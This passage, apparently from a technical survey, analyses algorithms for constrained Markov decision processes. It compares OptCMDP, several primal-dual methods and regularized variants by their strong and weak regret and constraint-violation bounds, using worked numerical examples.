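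3. Choose a policy and a plausible model together, so that the policy's expected reward in that model is as high as possible and its expected cost there is at most τ.
4. Play the policy for one episode and add the new observations to the data.

For rewards and costs, step 3 applies ordinary optimism by using the upper end of each reward interval and the lower end of each cost interval. Transition probabilities are harder to choose optimistically because raising the probability of one next state lowers that of another, and which state is better depends on what the policy does next. The probabilities also multiply the occupancy measure, so a program with both as unknowns is not linear.

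Efroni and colleagues get around this by making the product the unknown. Let zₕ(s, a, s′) be the probability that the learner is in state s at step h, takes action a and moves to s′. If p̂ is the observed frequency of that move and β the radius of its interval, the interval becomes the condition

(p̂ − β) Σ_y zₕ(s, a, y) ≤ zₕ(s, a, s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) Σ_y zₕ(s, a, y),

which is linear in z. Summing z over the next states gives back the ordinary occupancy measure, and from it the policy. The radius after n visits is

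β = 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n), with L = ln(6SAHK/δ),

so moves that almost always or almost never happen have narrower intervals.

Zuo and Stradi still use these variables in two linear programs, one to search for a strictly safe baseline and another to find the highest plausible cost of a fixed policy.

### An example with a shortcut

Suppose an episode has two steps and a cost limit of 0.2. The learner first chooses between a main road, which earns and costs nothing, and a shortcut, which earns 1 but leads with probability 0.4 to a hazard that costs 1. The best policy takes the shortcut half the time. The learner knows everything except the probability of reaching the hazard.

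Let x be the probability of taking the shortcut and z the probability of taking it and reaching the hazard. Assuming that the observed frequency equals the true one, 0.4, the program maximizes x subject to z ≤ 0.2 and (0.4 − β)x ≤ z ≤ (0.4 + β)x. The solution is x = 0.2/(0.4 − β) or x = 1, whichever is smaller. The table uses three states, a million episodes and δ = 0.05.

| Times the shortcut was taken | Hazard probability assumed | Probability of taking the shortcut | True expected cost |
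|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.400 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 0.345 | 58% | 0.232 |
| 100,000 | 0.385 | 52% | 0.208 |
| 500,000 | 0.393 | 51% | 0.203 |

The learner takes the shortcut in each of the first 1,300 or so episodes, at twice the permitted cost. After that the excess shrinks, but as long as the interval contains the true probability, its lower end is below 0.4, so the learner takes the shortcut more than half the time. It therefore exceeds the limit in practically every episode. The strong violation adds up to about 7,000 over the million episodes, an average of 0.007 per episode.

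### Why both strong measures stay small

The proof depends on the true optimal policy π\* remaining feasible for the program. If the intervals hold, the true transition model is one of the plausible ones. Under that model, π\* has a true cost of at most τ, and replacing every cost with its lower estimate can't increase this total. So π\* satisfies the program's constraint, which also means the program has a solution.

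Write R̃ₖ and G̃ₖ for the reward and cost that the program predicts for the policy πₖ it selects. Since the learner could have selected π\*, R̃ₖ is at least R(π\*). Since πₖ satisfies the constraint, G̃ₖ is at most τ. It follows that

R(π\*) − R(πₖ) ≤ R̃ₖ − R(πₖ) and G(πₖ) − τ ≤ G(πₖ) − G̃ₖ.

The right-hand sides no longer contain the unknown optimum, only the program's prediction errors for a policy that the learner plays. The absolute values of these errors also bound the positive parts of the left-hand sides, so the bounds don't rely on cancellation and apply to the strong measures.

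Unlike OPB, OptCMDP never has to mix π\* with a safe baseline to keep it feasible in the linear program. Its bounds therefore require no margin and hold even if the best any policy can do is meet the limit exactly. With several limits, the bound holds for each one, and the number of limits appears only inside a logarithm.

Stradi and colleagues rely on the same fact in SV-OPS, an algorithm for losses that change arbitrarily between episodes. Its set of optimistically safe occupancy measures always contains the truly safe ones and shrinks toward them as data accumulate.

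### Adding up the prediction errors

The rest of the proof adds up the prediction errors. A standard identity, the value difference lemma, splits the error for a whole episode into errors at the states the learner visits. At each visit, the estimated cost of the action may be off by roughly 1/√n after n earlier visits. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities may also contribute, in proportion to the cost of the remaining steps, which is at most about H.

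Let 𝒩 be the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The interval for a next state with probability p has radius about √(p/n). Since the probabilities sum to 1, their square roots sum to at most √𝒩, so the total transition error is about √(𝒩/n). The prediction error at one visit is therefore about H√(𝒩/n), ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that shrink faster.

At any one step h, the learner makes K visits in total, spread over SA pairs of states and actions. By the same sum as for a bandit with SA actions, the terms 1/√n add up to at most 2√(SAK). Summing over H steps and multiplying by H√𝒩 gives

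H²√(S𝒩AK),

for strong regret and strong violation alike.

### Which version of the bound to use

The theorem in the original paper has √(S𝒩H⁴K), the same expression without A. This can't be right in general, because for one state and one step it would give √K for any number of actions, while the regret of any bandit algorithm must grow as √(AK) in the worst case. The A seems to be lost in the last step of a lemma. Efroni and colleagues bound the sum of 1/√n by √(SAH²K), as above, but drop the A when they multiply by H√𝒩.

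Later papers differ on the form of these bounds. Yu and colleagues give both as H²√(S²AK), or equivalently H²S√(AK), which follows from the derivation above because 𝒩 cannot exceed S. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) considers limits that are themselves uncertain, and its own bounds keep the form without A. The version from Yu and colleagues is safer to use, but H²√(S𝒩AK) is tighter if each action is known to lead to only a few states.

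For a problem with 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, H²S√(AK) is about 4,500√K. Violation cannot exceed H per episode, or 10K in total, so the bound is uninformative until K passes 200,000. With at most three next states per action, the threshold falls to 30,000. After a million episodes, this tighter bound still allows an average excess of 1.7 per episode, before counting constants and logarithms.

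### A smaller program

The linear program for OptCMDP has on the order of S²AH variables and about as many constraints. In the problem above, that is 20,000 variables, and the learner must solve a new program before every episode. OptCMDP-bonus, also from Efroni and colleagues, reduces the number of variables to SAH, or 1,000.

The algorithm plans with the observed frequencies as if they were exact, instead of searching over transition models. To compensate, it subtracts a bonus from each cost estimate and adds the same bonus to each reward estimate. The bonus is the radius for the cost plus H times the sum of the radii for all next states. This is large enough that π\* still looks at least as good and at least as safe as it really is, so the proof begins the same way.

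The main term of the bound is unchanged, but the term that does not grow with K (apart from logarithms) is much larger:

| Algorithm | Variables | Lower-order term, as printed | Value for H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, 𝒩 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | S²AH | (√𝒩 + H)H²SA | 120,000 |
| OptCMDP-bonus | SAH | S²H⁴A(𝒩H + S) | 1 billion |

The proof for OptCMDP appears to drop a factor of S from this term as well, and restoring it would raise the term to about 2 million. The lower-order term for OptCMDP-bonus is a billion, so its guarantee is vacuous in this problem for the first 100 million episodes.

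The bonus can be far larger than any real cost. Suppose an action leads to three equally likely next states, and the learner has taken it 10,000 times at the same state and step. With a million episodes planned and δ = 0.05, the bonus is still about 3.9, although no mean cost exceeds 1. The optimistic cost of the action is then around −3 or lower. Over an episode, the predictions can fall far below zero, even though real costs cannot be negative.

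Without a cost limit, the usual remedy is to replace impossible values with zero or H while planning backward from the last step. Planning backward fails when there is a limit, and Efroni and colleagues could not find a way to express the truncation in terms of occupancy measures. They left open whether any efficient algorithm can solve the truncated problem.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Both algorithms guarantee that the violation per episode tends to zero, but neither prevents unsafe episodes. Optimism makes these most likely at the start because, before any data is collected, every cost could be zero, so the program's constraint excludes no policies. Avoiding unsafe episodes altogether requires a pessimistic program and a safe starting policy.

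The other limitation is computation, which Efroni and colleagues expect to be prohibitive even for the smaller program when there are many states. Their OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP algorithms avoid solving a constrained problem in every episode, but have bounds only on the weak measures.

### Faster learning on easier problems

The √K rate holds even for the hardest problem of a given size. In ordinary bandits, a gap between the best action and the others allows much faster learning. With a cost limit there seems to be no such gap, because the best policy usually randomizes, and changing its probabilities slightly gives a policy that is almost as good.

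Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use the linear program to find a gap between the best solution and the next best. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of permitted occupancy measures, and the gap between corners is positive because the set has finitely many of them.

A corner is determined by its basis, meaning which variables are above zero and which limits hold exactly. In the three-action bandit with a limit of 0.5, the optimal basis consists of actions A and B, with the cost limit holding exactly. Once the learner knows this, it has only two equations to solve:

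q(A) + q(B) = 1 and 0.3q(A) + 0.9q(B) = 0.5,

which give q(B) = 1/3. Without A, the best reward falls from 0.6 to 0.556, and without B it falls to 0.4. The smaller loss, 0.044, measures how hard it is to identify the right actions. (Dropping the limit would change the optimum by 0.4, so it is easy to see that the limit matters.)

Their algorithm first identifies the basis. It removes one variable at a time and solves the estimated program again. If the value changes by less than the estimation error, the variable stays out. The algorithm then tests the limits in a similar way.

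With the basis fixed, putting the learner's estimates directly into the equations gives a solution that is off by about 1/√N after N samples of every state and action. Jiang and Ye instead apply the limit to the average over the whole run. If the limit is 0.5 and the sampled solutions have averaged a cost of 0.52 by the halfway point, the learner solves the remaining equations with a limit of 0.48. Later solutions offset earlier errors, so the average solution is off by only about ln(N)/N.

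The number of samples needed for an accuracy of ε therefore grows as 1/ε, up to logarithms, instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.001, this could reduce the number of samples a thousandfold, but the other factors in the bound can outweigh the reduction. The episodic version is proportional to (SH + m)³SA, where m is the number of limits, and inversely proportional to the squared gap. It also depends on the smallest positive entry of the optimal occupancy measure and on how sensitive the equations are to errors. For the three-action example, these factors come to more than 500,000. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is smaller than A/ε² only when ε is below a few millionths.

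Unlike the theorems for OptCMDP, Jiang and Ye's result assumes a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, and it covers only the final averaged policy, which may exceed the limit by ε. Their extension to a real environment collects data with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state, but it does not bound the costs incurred during data collection.

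## Primal-dual methods that bound the total violation

OptCMDP solves a linear program before every episode because the cost limit rules out planning backward from the last step. A primal-dual method drops the limit and instead subtracts the cost, times a multiplier, from the reward. With the multiplier fixed, backward planning works again. To find the right multiplier, the method raises it after episodes that exceed the cost limit and lowers it after episodes that stay under.

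### A price on cost

The price is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and the quantity to maximize is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[G(π) − τ].

In the three-action example, B has the highest reward after the penalty if λ is below 1, A if λ is between 1 and 4/3, and C if λ is higher. At λ = 1, A, B and every mixture of the two are worth 0.1 after the penalty. Adding λτ = 0.5 gives 0.6, the optimum of the constrained problem. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds for CMDPs in general. The optimal multiplier λ\* is also the increase in the best reward per unit of a slight increase in the limit. Here λ\* = 1, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the best reward from 0.6 to 0.61.

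Even the optimal λ does not determine the optimal policy. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is the same for A, B and the optimal mixture, but a backward planner returns only one action. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes for a learner that already knows all the means, starts at λ = 0, and changes λ by 0.01 times the excess cost.

| Episode | Price | Actions since the previous row | Weak violation | Strong violation |
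|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | B | 40 | 40 |
| 250 | 1 | B | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | B in one episode of three, otherwise A | about 100 | about 200 |
| 10,000 | about 1 | B in one episode of three, otherwise A | about 100 | about 1,400 |

As long as the dual variable stays above zero, the weak violation equals the variable's current value divided by the step size, here 1/0.01 = 100. Bounding the dual variable therefore bounds the weak violation.

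### Replanning or adjusting the policy

Efroni and colleagues analyse two algorithms of this kind for unknown environments. OptDual-CMDP replans completely in each episode, using the same intervals as OptCMDP:

1. Choose the policy πₖ and the plausible model that together give the highest optimistic reward minus λₖ times the optimistic cost.
2. With G̃ₖ for the predicted cost of πₖ and η for the step size, set λₖ₊₁ = max{0, λₖ + η(G̃ₖ − τ)}.
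3. Play πₖ and add the new observations to the data.

The learner can carry out the first step, including choosing the model, by backward planning, because it can pick the most favorable transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP does not look for the best policy at the current price. It evaluates the policy it already has and shifts it slightly. Let Qₖ(s, a) be the predicted reward minus λₖ times the predicted cost from the current step onward, if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows πₖ. The new policy is

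πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp(ζQₖ(s, a)),

with a small step size ζ. The price changes as in OptDual-CMDP but may not exceed a cap. In the three-action example with 10,000 episodes, the prescribed ζ is about 0.007 if A serves as the strictly safe policy in the formula. Starting from equal probabilities and a price of zero, the first update raises the probability of B from 33.3% to only 33.5%.

For 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, evaluating a policy takes about 20,000 multiplications for the reward and as many for the cost, while the linear program for OptCMDP has 20,000 variables. Backward evaluation also solves a problem Efroni and colleagues had with OptCMDP-bonus, whose predicted costs could fall far below zero. OptPrimalDual-CMDP uses the same bonuses but replaces negative predictions with zero at each step. In this example, the replacement reduces the stated lower-order term from a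 billion to 120,000.

### How high the price can go

A strictly safe policy π₀ limits the optimal price. At λ\*, no policy can have a Lagrangian above R(π\*), so

R(π₀) + λ\*[τ − G(π₀)] ≤ R(π\*).

Rearranging gives λ\* ≤ M, where M is the reward gap between the optimum and π₀, divided by π₀'s margin. The gap is at most H, and some policy has the Slater margin ρ, so λ\* is at most H/ρ. In the example, H/ρ is 2, M is 1.2 when π₀ is C and 1 when π₀ is A, and λ\* is also 1.

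The proof for both algorithms starts from optimism, as for OptCMDP. OptDual-CMDP could have chosen π\* with the true model, so the Lagrangian it predicts for its own policy is at least R(π\*). Combining this with a standard inequality for the price update gives, for any fixed price λ,

Σ[R(π\*) − R̃ₖ] + λ Σ(G̃ₖ − τ) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηH²K/2,

where R̃ₖ is the predicted reward. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret, apart from prediction errors. To bound the violation V, set λ to some value U and η to U/(H√K). The right-hand side becomes UH√K. Exceeding the limit can't earn more than λ\* per unit, so the regret is at least −λ\*V. Again leaving out prediction errors,

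V ≤ UH√K/(U − λ\*),

which is 2H√K if U = 2λ\*.

The cap on the learner's Lagrange multiplier must therefore be well above λ\*. Efroni and colleagues set it to M in OptPrimalDual-CMDP, but a lemma in their proof requires at least 2λ\*. With A as the safe policy in the example, M equals λ\* and the argument gives no bound. A cap of 2M fixes the proof and changes only constants. The designer must supply M or an upper bound on it, because both algorithms use it to set their step sizes, but does not need to know a safe policy.

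With one limit, and with the factor A that the printed bounds leave out, the main terms are these:

| Algorithm | Regret | Weak violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | H²√(S𝒩AK) + MH√K | (1 + 1/M) H²√(S𝒩AK) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√(S𝒩AK) + (1 + M)H²√K | (1 + 1/M) H²√(S𝒩AK) + H²√K |

A large multiplier increases regret more for OptPrimalDual-CMDP than for OptDual-CMDP, because its policy moves in small steps and loses reward in proportion to the range of Q, which can be as large as H(1 + M). In the problem above, with at most three next states per action, the regret term that both algorithms share is about 1,700√K. If ρ = 1 and M = H/ρ = 10, the multiplier adds 100√K for OptDual-CMDP and 1,100√K for OptPrimalDual-CMDP. If ρ = 0.1, it adds 1,000√K and 10,100√K, respectively.

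### Why the bounds allow offsetting

OptCMDP chooses only policies that it predicts will meet the limit, so an episode can be unsafe only if a prediction is wrong. A primal-dual learner makes no such prediction for individual episodes. The inequality above bounds a sum in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, so only the average policy has to be nearly safe.

Efroni and colleagues suspected that this was more than a weakness of their proof, and the three-action example confirms it for OptDual-CMDP. Backward planning makes the learner play A, B or C in each episode, not a mixture of them. If regret and weak violation both grow more slowly than K, the share of episodes in which it plays B must approach one third, because no other combination is both nearly optimal and nearly safe. Each of those episodes exceeds the limit by 0.4, so strong violation grows as about 0.13K. OptPrimalDual-CMDP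 plays randomized policies and could settle on the optimal mixture, but its policies tend to oscillate around it unless the algorithm damps the oscillation.

### A margin that shrinks over time

Liu and colleagues reduce the weak violation from order √K to a constant. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, replans fully like OptDual-CMDP and keeps its optimistic cost estimates, but updates the multiplier as though the limit were lower by a margin εₖ:

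λₖ₊₁ = max{0, λₖ + G̃ₖ + εₖ − τ}.

The margin is roughly

εₖ ≈ 5H²√(S³A ln(k/δ′)/k),

where δ′ is δ divided by 16S²AH. It shrinks almost as fast as 1/√k, which is also how fast the average prediction error shrinks. (The multiplier here moves in steps of size 1, and the learner divides it by dH√k to get the price it uses in planning.)

The update implies that G̃ₖ − τ is at most λₖ₊₁ − λₖ − εₖ. Adding up the episodes, and splitting each true cost into the predicted cost and the prediction error, gives

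Σ[G(πₖ) − τ] ≤ Σ[G(πₖ) − G̃ₖ] + λ_{K+1} − Σεₖ.

Apart from terms that grow more slowly, the three parts are:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors | at most 8H²√(S³AK ln(K/δ′)) |
| Final multiplier | at most 8H²√K |
| Total margin, subtracted | about 10H²√(S³AK ln(K/δ′)) |

The total margin grows faster than the other two parts combined, because the final multiplier lacks the factor √(S³A ln(K/δ′)). This leaves a constant from the early episodes, when εₖ is too large for any policy to meet the lowered limit. That phase can last on the order of H⁴S³A/d² episodes, so the constant can be very large. Over a long enough run, the bound on the sum falls below zero, which means that later episodes have stayed far enough under the limit to offset the early excess.

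The designer pays for this in reward. Suppose some policy is below the limit by d. Playing it with probability ε/d, and π\* otherwise, meets a limit lowered by ε and loses at most εH/d. Summed over all episodes, the loss is of order

(H³/d)√(S³AK),

or H/d times the order of the prediction errors. With 10 steps and d = 0.1, that factor is 100. It can overstate the loss considerably: in the three-action example, lowering the limit by ε costs only ε, while the bound allows 5ε.

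Unsafe episodes can continue even when the weak violation is constant. OptPess-PrimalDual also plans backward and plays one action per state, so in the three-action example it keeps playing B in about a third of its episodes.

### Learning without a transition model

The algorithms so far estimate the probability of every transition. Triple-Q, from *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), stores only two tables, one for future reward and one for future utility (the quantity that has to stay above a floor). With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, each table has 1,000 entries, compared with 20,000 transition probabilities. The third "Q" is a virtual queue, a running overestimate of the violation, which serves as the multiplier. At each step the learner takes the action with the best combination of the three.

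*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes the design as working on two time scales. The tables change at every step, but the queue changes only once per frame, a long block of episodes. This gives the tables time to adjust, since each change to the queue changes the policy whose values they estimate. The designer must supply only H, S, A and K, whereas OptPess-PrimalDual also needs d.

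Triple-Q's regret bound is of order H⁴√(SA)K^(4/5)/ρ. For a million episodes, K^(4/5) is about 63,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. With the sizes above and ρ = 1, the bound is larger than the maximum possible regret, HK, until K reaches 10²⁰. The paper also proves "zero constraint violation" for sufficiently large K, but this refers to the total over all episodes, so individual episodes may still violate the constraint.

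### Unknown limits and sampled models

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* extends OptPrimalDual-CMDP to constraints whose limits are unknown, such as the speed limit in an unfamiliar country. Its algorithm, SPOT, receives a noisy reading of the limit along with each reward and cost. It averages the readings from the most recent fraction γ of its history, with γ fixed, and puts an interval around the average. It then updates the dual variable using either the strict or the lenient end of the interval. Regret and weak violation both grow as √K.

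The paper presents the choice between the two ends as a trade-off between safety and reward, but its theorems show the drawback of strictness more clearly than the benefit. With one limit, the strict version multiplies the price-dependent part of the regret bound by √(SA/γ), which is about 14 for 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.5. The violation bounds have the same order in both versions. The method discards old readings because limits may change, but the theorems compare the estimates with a fixed average limit, so discarding readings only weakens the bounds.

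Safe PSRL handles uncertainty about the transitions by posterior sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one at random, and plans as if that model were true, so it needs no optimistic bonus. According to *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023), it was the first posterior sampling algorithm to combine bounded violation with near-optimal regret. Bayesian guarantees of this type usually average over the prior, so they are weaker for any one environment than a bound that holds for all environments.

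### Tasks that never restart

A changing Lagrange multiplier is harder to handle when there are no episodes and the constraint applies to a long-run average. Proofs of the √T rate over T steps require the planner's value functions to change little from one plan to the next, but every change in the multiplier alters them. If the learner updates the multiplier once per block of H steps, the error is of order √(HT), and H has to grow with T. The best computationally efficient methods with high-probability guarantees had reached only a T^(2/3) rate without stronger assumptions about how states connect.

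Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, obtain √T bounds on both regret and weak violation by making the running violation z part of the state. The learner incurs a penalty of Φ(z′) − Φ(z) whenever a step changes the total from z to z′. The function Φ is zero for negative z, quadratic up to √T, and linear beyond that with slope 2/ρ, where ρ is now a margin per step. The slope of Φ acts as the penalty per unit of violation, so this penalty depends on the state and the reward function never changes. Adding z to the state gives the learner nothing more to learn, because the method assumes that the rewards and costs are known and only the transitions are unknown.

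The payments cancel from one step to the next, leaving only Φ at the final violation. A regret bound for the enlarged problem therefore becomes

Regret + Φ(z) ≤ order √T.

Each unit of violation beyond √T adds a penalty of 2/ρ but gains the learner at most λ\* ≤ 1/ρ. As in the episodic proof, the largest multiplier is at least twice the optimal multiplier λ\*. The violation can therefore exceed √T by only a constant factor, up to logarithms.

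In simulations of 32,000 steps, the method had lower regret and violation than a recent primal-dual algorithm, and the violation of two other methods grew linearly. The method must be given ρ and two measures of how much the starting state matters. Its running time is polynomial, of order S²AT^(5/2), but that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps.

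## Primal-dual methods whose unsafe episodes are not offset

As long as the policy of OptPrimalDual-CMDP oscillates around the best mixture of A and B, unsafe episodes continue no matter how long the algorithm runs. Later algorithms either damp the oscillation or change how the learner sets the weight on cost.

### Why the policy circles the optimum

Suppose the learner knows all the means and uses only A and B. With q for the probability of B and λ for the price, the Lagrangian is

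0.4 + 0.2λ + 0.6q(1 − λ).

The learner therefore raises q while the multiplier λ is below 1 and lowers q while λ is above 1. The multiplier rises while q is above 1/3, where the expected cost exceeds 0.5, and falls while q is below 1/3. Both stay constant at the optimum, q = 1/3 and λ = 1, but the learner overshoots it. When q comes down to 1/3, λ is still far above 1 because it rose the whole time q was above 1/3. So q keeps falling, and by the time λ is back at 1, q is far below 1/3.

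The distance from the optimum can be measured by the potential

Φ = KL(π\*, π) + ½(λ\* − λ)²,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. If the policy and the price use the same small step size, whatever one term loses the other gains, and Φ stays constant. A learner that starts at q = 1/2 with a price of zero soon swings between q = 0.04 and q = 0.80, and its expected cost swings between 0.32 and 0.78.

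For a given step size, each cycle adds a fixed amount to the strong violation. The dual variable rises by the step size times the constraint violation, and it climbs from 0 to 2 in every cycle. With a step size of 0.01, each cycle therefore adds 2/0.01 = 200 over about 2,600 episodes, an average of 0.08 per episode. With a step size of 0.1, each cycle adds 20 over 260 episodes, so the average is the same.

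Müller and colleagues saw the same in their simulation, which averaged five runs and used the best of six parameter settings for each algorithm. A larger learning rate made the plain method swing faster but did not make the swings smaller. They warn that the plain method's strong regret can appear to level off on a plot, although the swings persist in the individual policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows similar oscillation in a bandit with two actions.

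### The open question

Efroni and colleagues left open whether algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier could match the strong bounds of their linear programming methods. This matters in practice because most deep reinforcement learning methods for constrained problems adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and none of them could solve a linear program over every state.

Müller and colleagues describe two earlier partial solutions. One, a dual algorithm with an extra penalty term, had a strong bound but was slow to compute. The other updated both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, but needed exponential running time for its guarantee.

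### Damping the swings

Their own algorithm, from 2024, builds on *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), which treats a known model. The idea is to add two terms to the Lagrangian:

R(π) − λ[G(π) − τ] + κ[entropy(π) + ½λ²].

The learner maximizes this over policies and minimizes it over the Lagrange multipliers. The entropy term rewards randomizing, and the quadratic term penalizes large multipliers. The weight κ sets the strength of both terms. Each update first scales every multiplier by 1 − ηκ, where η is the step size, and also pulls the policy slightly toward equal probabilities.

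With these terms, the potential is now measured from the optimum of the regularized problem. Apart from step-size and estimation errors, each episode multiplies the potential by at most 1 − ηκ. But the regularized optimum differs from the true one, and its expected cost exceeds the limit by exactly κ times the price at that point. The table shows this effect in the example with only A and B and a step size of 0.01.

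| Weight κ | Probability of B at the regularized optimum | Expected cost there | Episodes to halve the potential, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.600 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 35% | 0.510 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 33.5% | 0.501 | 69,000 |

Strong damping leads quickly to an unsafe policy, and weak damping leads slowly to a nearly safe one.

### Where K^0.93 comes from

For an unknown environment, Müller and colleagues combine these updates with optimistic estimates, including an optimistic estimate of future entropy. Each episode requires only policy evaluations, as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP. They bound the excess cost in episode k by

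H^(3/2) √(2Φₖ) + κλ_max + (H²/ρ + κH ln A)/λ_max,

where λ_max is the cap on the price. The second term calls for a low cap and the third for a high one. The high cap is there because, with several limits, the proof can only separate the violation of one limit from the combined penalty if the price has room to rise. Estimation errors also add a term of order ηλ_max√K to the potential, so η has to be small, which slows the damping.

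They choose κ = K^(−1/7), η of order K^(−5/7) and λ_max of order K^(1/14), which makes the estimation error, the second term and the third term all of order K^(−1/14). Summing over K episodes gives K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, for both strong regret and strong violation.

This answered the question of Efroni and colleagues, but the rate is slow. Halving a quantity of order K^(−1/14) takes 16,384 times as many episodes. The simulations used hand-tuned parameters because, with the theoretical ones, the benefit over the plain method would have taken many episodes to appear. They therefore support the damping mechanism but provide little evidence about the theorem's rate.

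### Convergence in a run of any length

Müller and colleagues fix κ for the whole run, so a learner that continues past K episodes keeps the same bias. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, let the parameters shrink instead. Their algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, uses a step size of about k^(−11/14) and a weight of about k^(−1/7) in episode k, so the bias tends to zero. The product of the two is about k^(−13/14), whose sum over all episodes is infinite, so the total damping grows without limit.

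Ordinary exploration bonuses contain ln K, which is undefined when a run has no planned end. UOpt-RPGPD replaces this term with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of visits.

With high probability, for all ε simultaneously, the number of episodes whose policy earns more than ε below the optimal reward or exceeds the constraint limit by more than ε is at most of order 1/ε⁷. Since this number is finite for every ε, the policy must converge to the optimum. Summing the reward shortfalls and constraint violations over K episodes gives bounds of order K^(6/7) on strong regret and strong violation.

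Kitamura and colleagues also removed one component of their algorithm at a time, in a random problem with 30 states, three actions and ten steps. Without regularization, the policy oscillated; with fixed parameters, it settled on a biased solution; and with the ordinary bonus, it learned slowly. They plotted a single run but report similar results with other random seeds. Their 1/ε⁷ bound also includes a factor of H²⁵, so for ten steps it far exceeds any feasible number of episodes.

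### Setting the price afresh after each episode

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach √K for both strong regret and strong violation without regularization. After each episode, their algorithm, CPD-PO, uses optimistic costs to estimate the expected cost of the policy it has just played. It sets the Lagrange multiplier to 0 if the estimate is within the limit and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise. The multiplier doesn't accumulate across episodes, so it can't still be high after the policy has become safe.

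In the example, the high penalty multiplier is 2/0.5 = 4. After the penalty, a mixture has value 0.4 + 0.6q for q up to 1/3 and 1.2 − 1.8q beyond that. The value peaks at 0.6 when q = 1/3, so a learner that moves toward higher values approaches the optimum from either side.

The proof is short if one ignores estimation errors:

1. The optimal price is at most H/ρ, so a policy that exceeds the limit by v can earn at most R(π\*) + Hv/ρ.
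2. The penalty on that policy is (H + 1)v/ρ, which leaves its value at least v/ρ below R(π\*).
3. A safe policy has no penalty and can't earn more than R(π\*).
4. So every episode falls short of R(π\*) by zero or more after the penalty, and no episode can offset another.

An ordinary regret bound on the penalized values therefore controls the strong measures. If the total shortfall is of order √K/ρ, the sum of the excesses divided by ρ is at most of that order. Multiplying by ρ shows that the strong violation is of order √K, with no factor 1/ρ. Estimation errors weaken each step slightly, but their total is also of order √K.

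The jumps in the dual variable also make the policy's objective change abruptly between episodes. CPD-PO therefore updates its policy with PO-DB, an existing method whose regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses. PO-DB optimizes state by state rather than over occupancy measures.

Stradi and colleagues count the states of different steps separately. With S states at each of H steps, their main terms are

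H⁴S√(AK)/ρ for strong regret and H⁴S√(AK) for strong violation.

With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, CPD-PO's violation bound is about 447,000√K, a hundred times the bound for OptCMDP. It is uninformative until K passes two billion, compared with 200,000 for OptCMDP. CPD-PO takes less computation than OptCMDP's linear program, but its guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes, even though the rate in K is the same. CPD-PO also needs ρ as an input, while OptCMDP does not.

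*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents OMDPD, an algorithm that needs no margin. OMDPD adds up only the positive excesses and applies a penalty that grows exponentially with the total, so safe episodes never lower the penalty. Strong violation is of order √K even if an adversary changes the cost function in every episode, provided that the learner sees the full function afterwards. The optimal policy it competes with must then be safe under all of those cost functions. OMDPD optimizes over occupancy measures, so it gives up much of the computational advantage. Its √K bound on reward is for ordinary regret, although Zuo and colleagues list it as strong.

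### A margin that covers each episode's error

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, returns to regularization and adds a shrinking safety margin. Liu and colleagues had used such a margin to keep weak violation constant, by making the margins add up to more than the errors. That condition is not enough to bound strong violation. Suppose the margin is 0.2 in every episode and the error alternates between 0.3 and 0. Over each pair of episodes, the margins exceed the errors by a total of 0.1, so the weak violation falls. But every other episode is still 0.1 over the limit, so the strong violation grows without bound.

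FlexDOME therefore needs a margin that is at least as large as the error in each late episode. With κₖ for the weight and εₖ for the margin in episode k, the excess cost is at most

max{0, H^(3/2) √(2Φₖ) + 4Hκₖ/ρ − εₖ}.

Zuo and colleagues set the step size to k^(−5/6) and the weight to k^(−1/6), and work out how fast each part of the error shrinks:

| Source of the error | Size in episode k |
|---|---|
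| Starting policy and price | k^(−1/2) |
| Finite step size | k^(−1/3) |
| Estimation | k^(−1/6), with a logarithmic factor |
| Regularization | k^(−1/6) |

The first rate follows from the product of step size and weight, which is 1/k. The sum of these products grows as ln k, so the initial potential shrinks roughly as 1/k and its square root as k^(−1/2). A margin of order k^(−1/6), with a large enough constant and a logarithmic factor, eventually exceeds all four errors combined. From then on the maximum is zero, so only the early episodes contribute to the violation.

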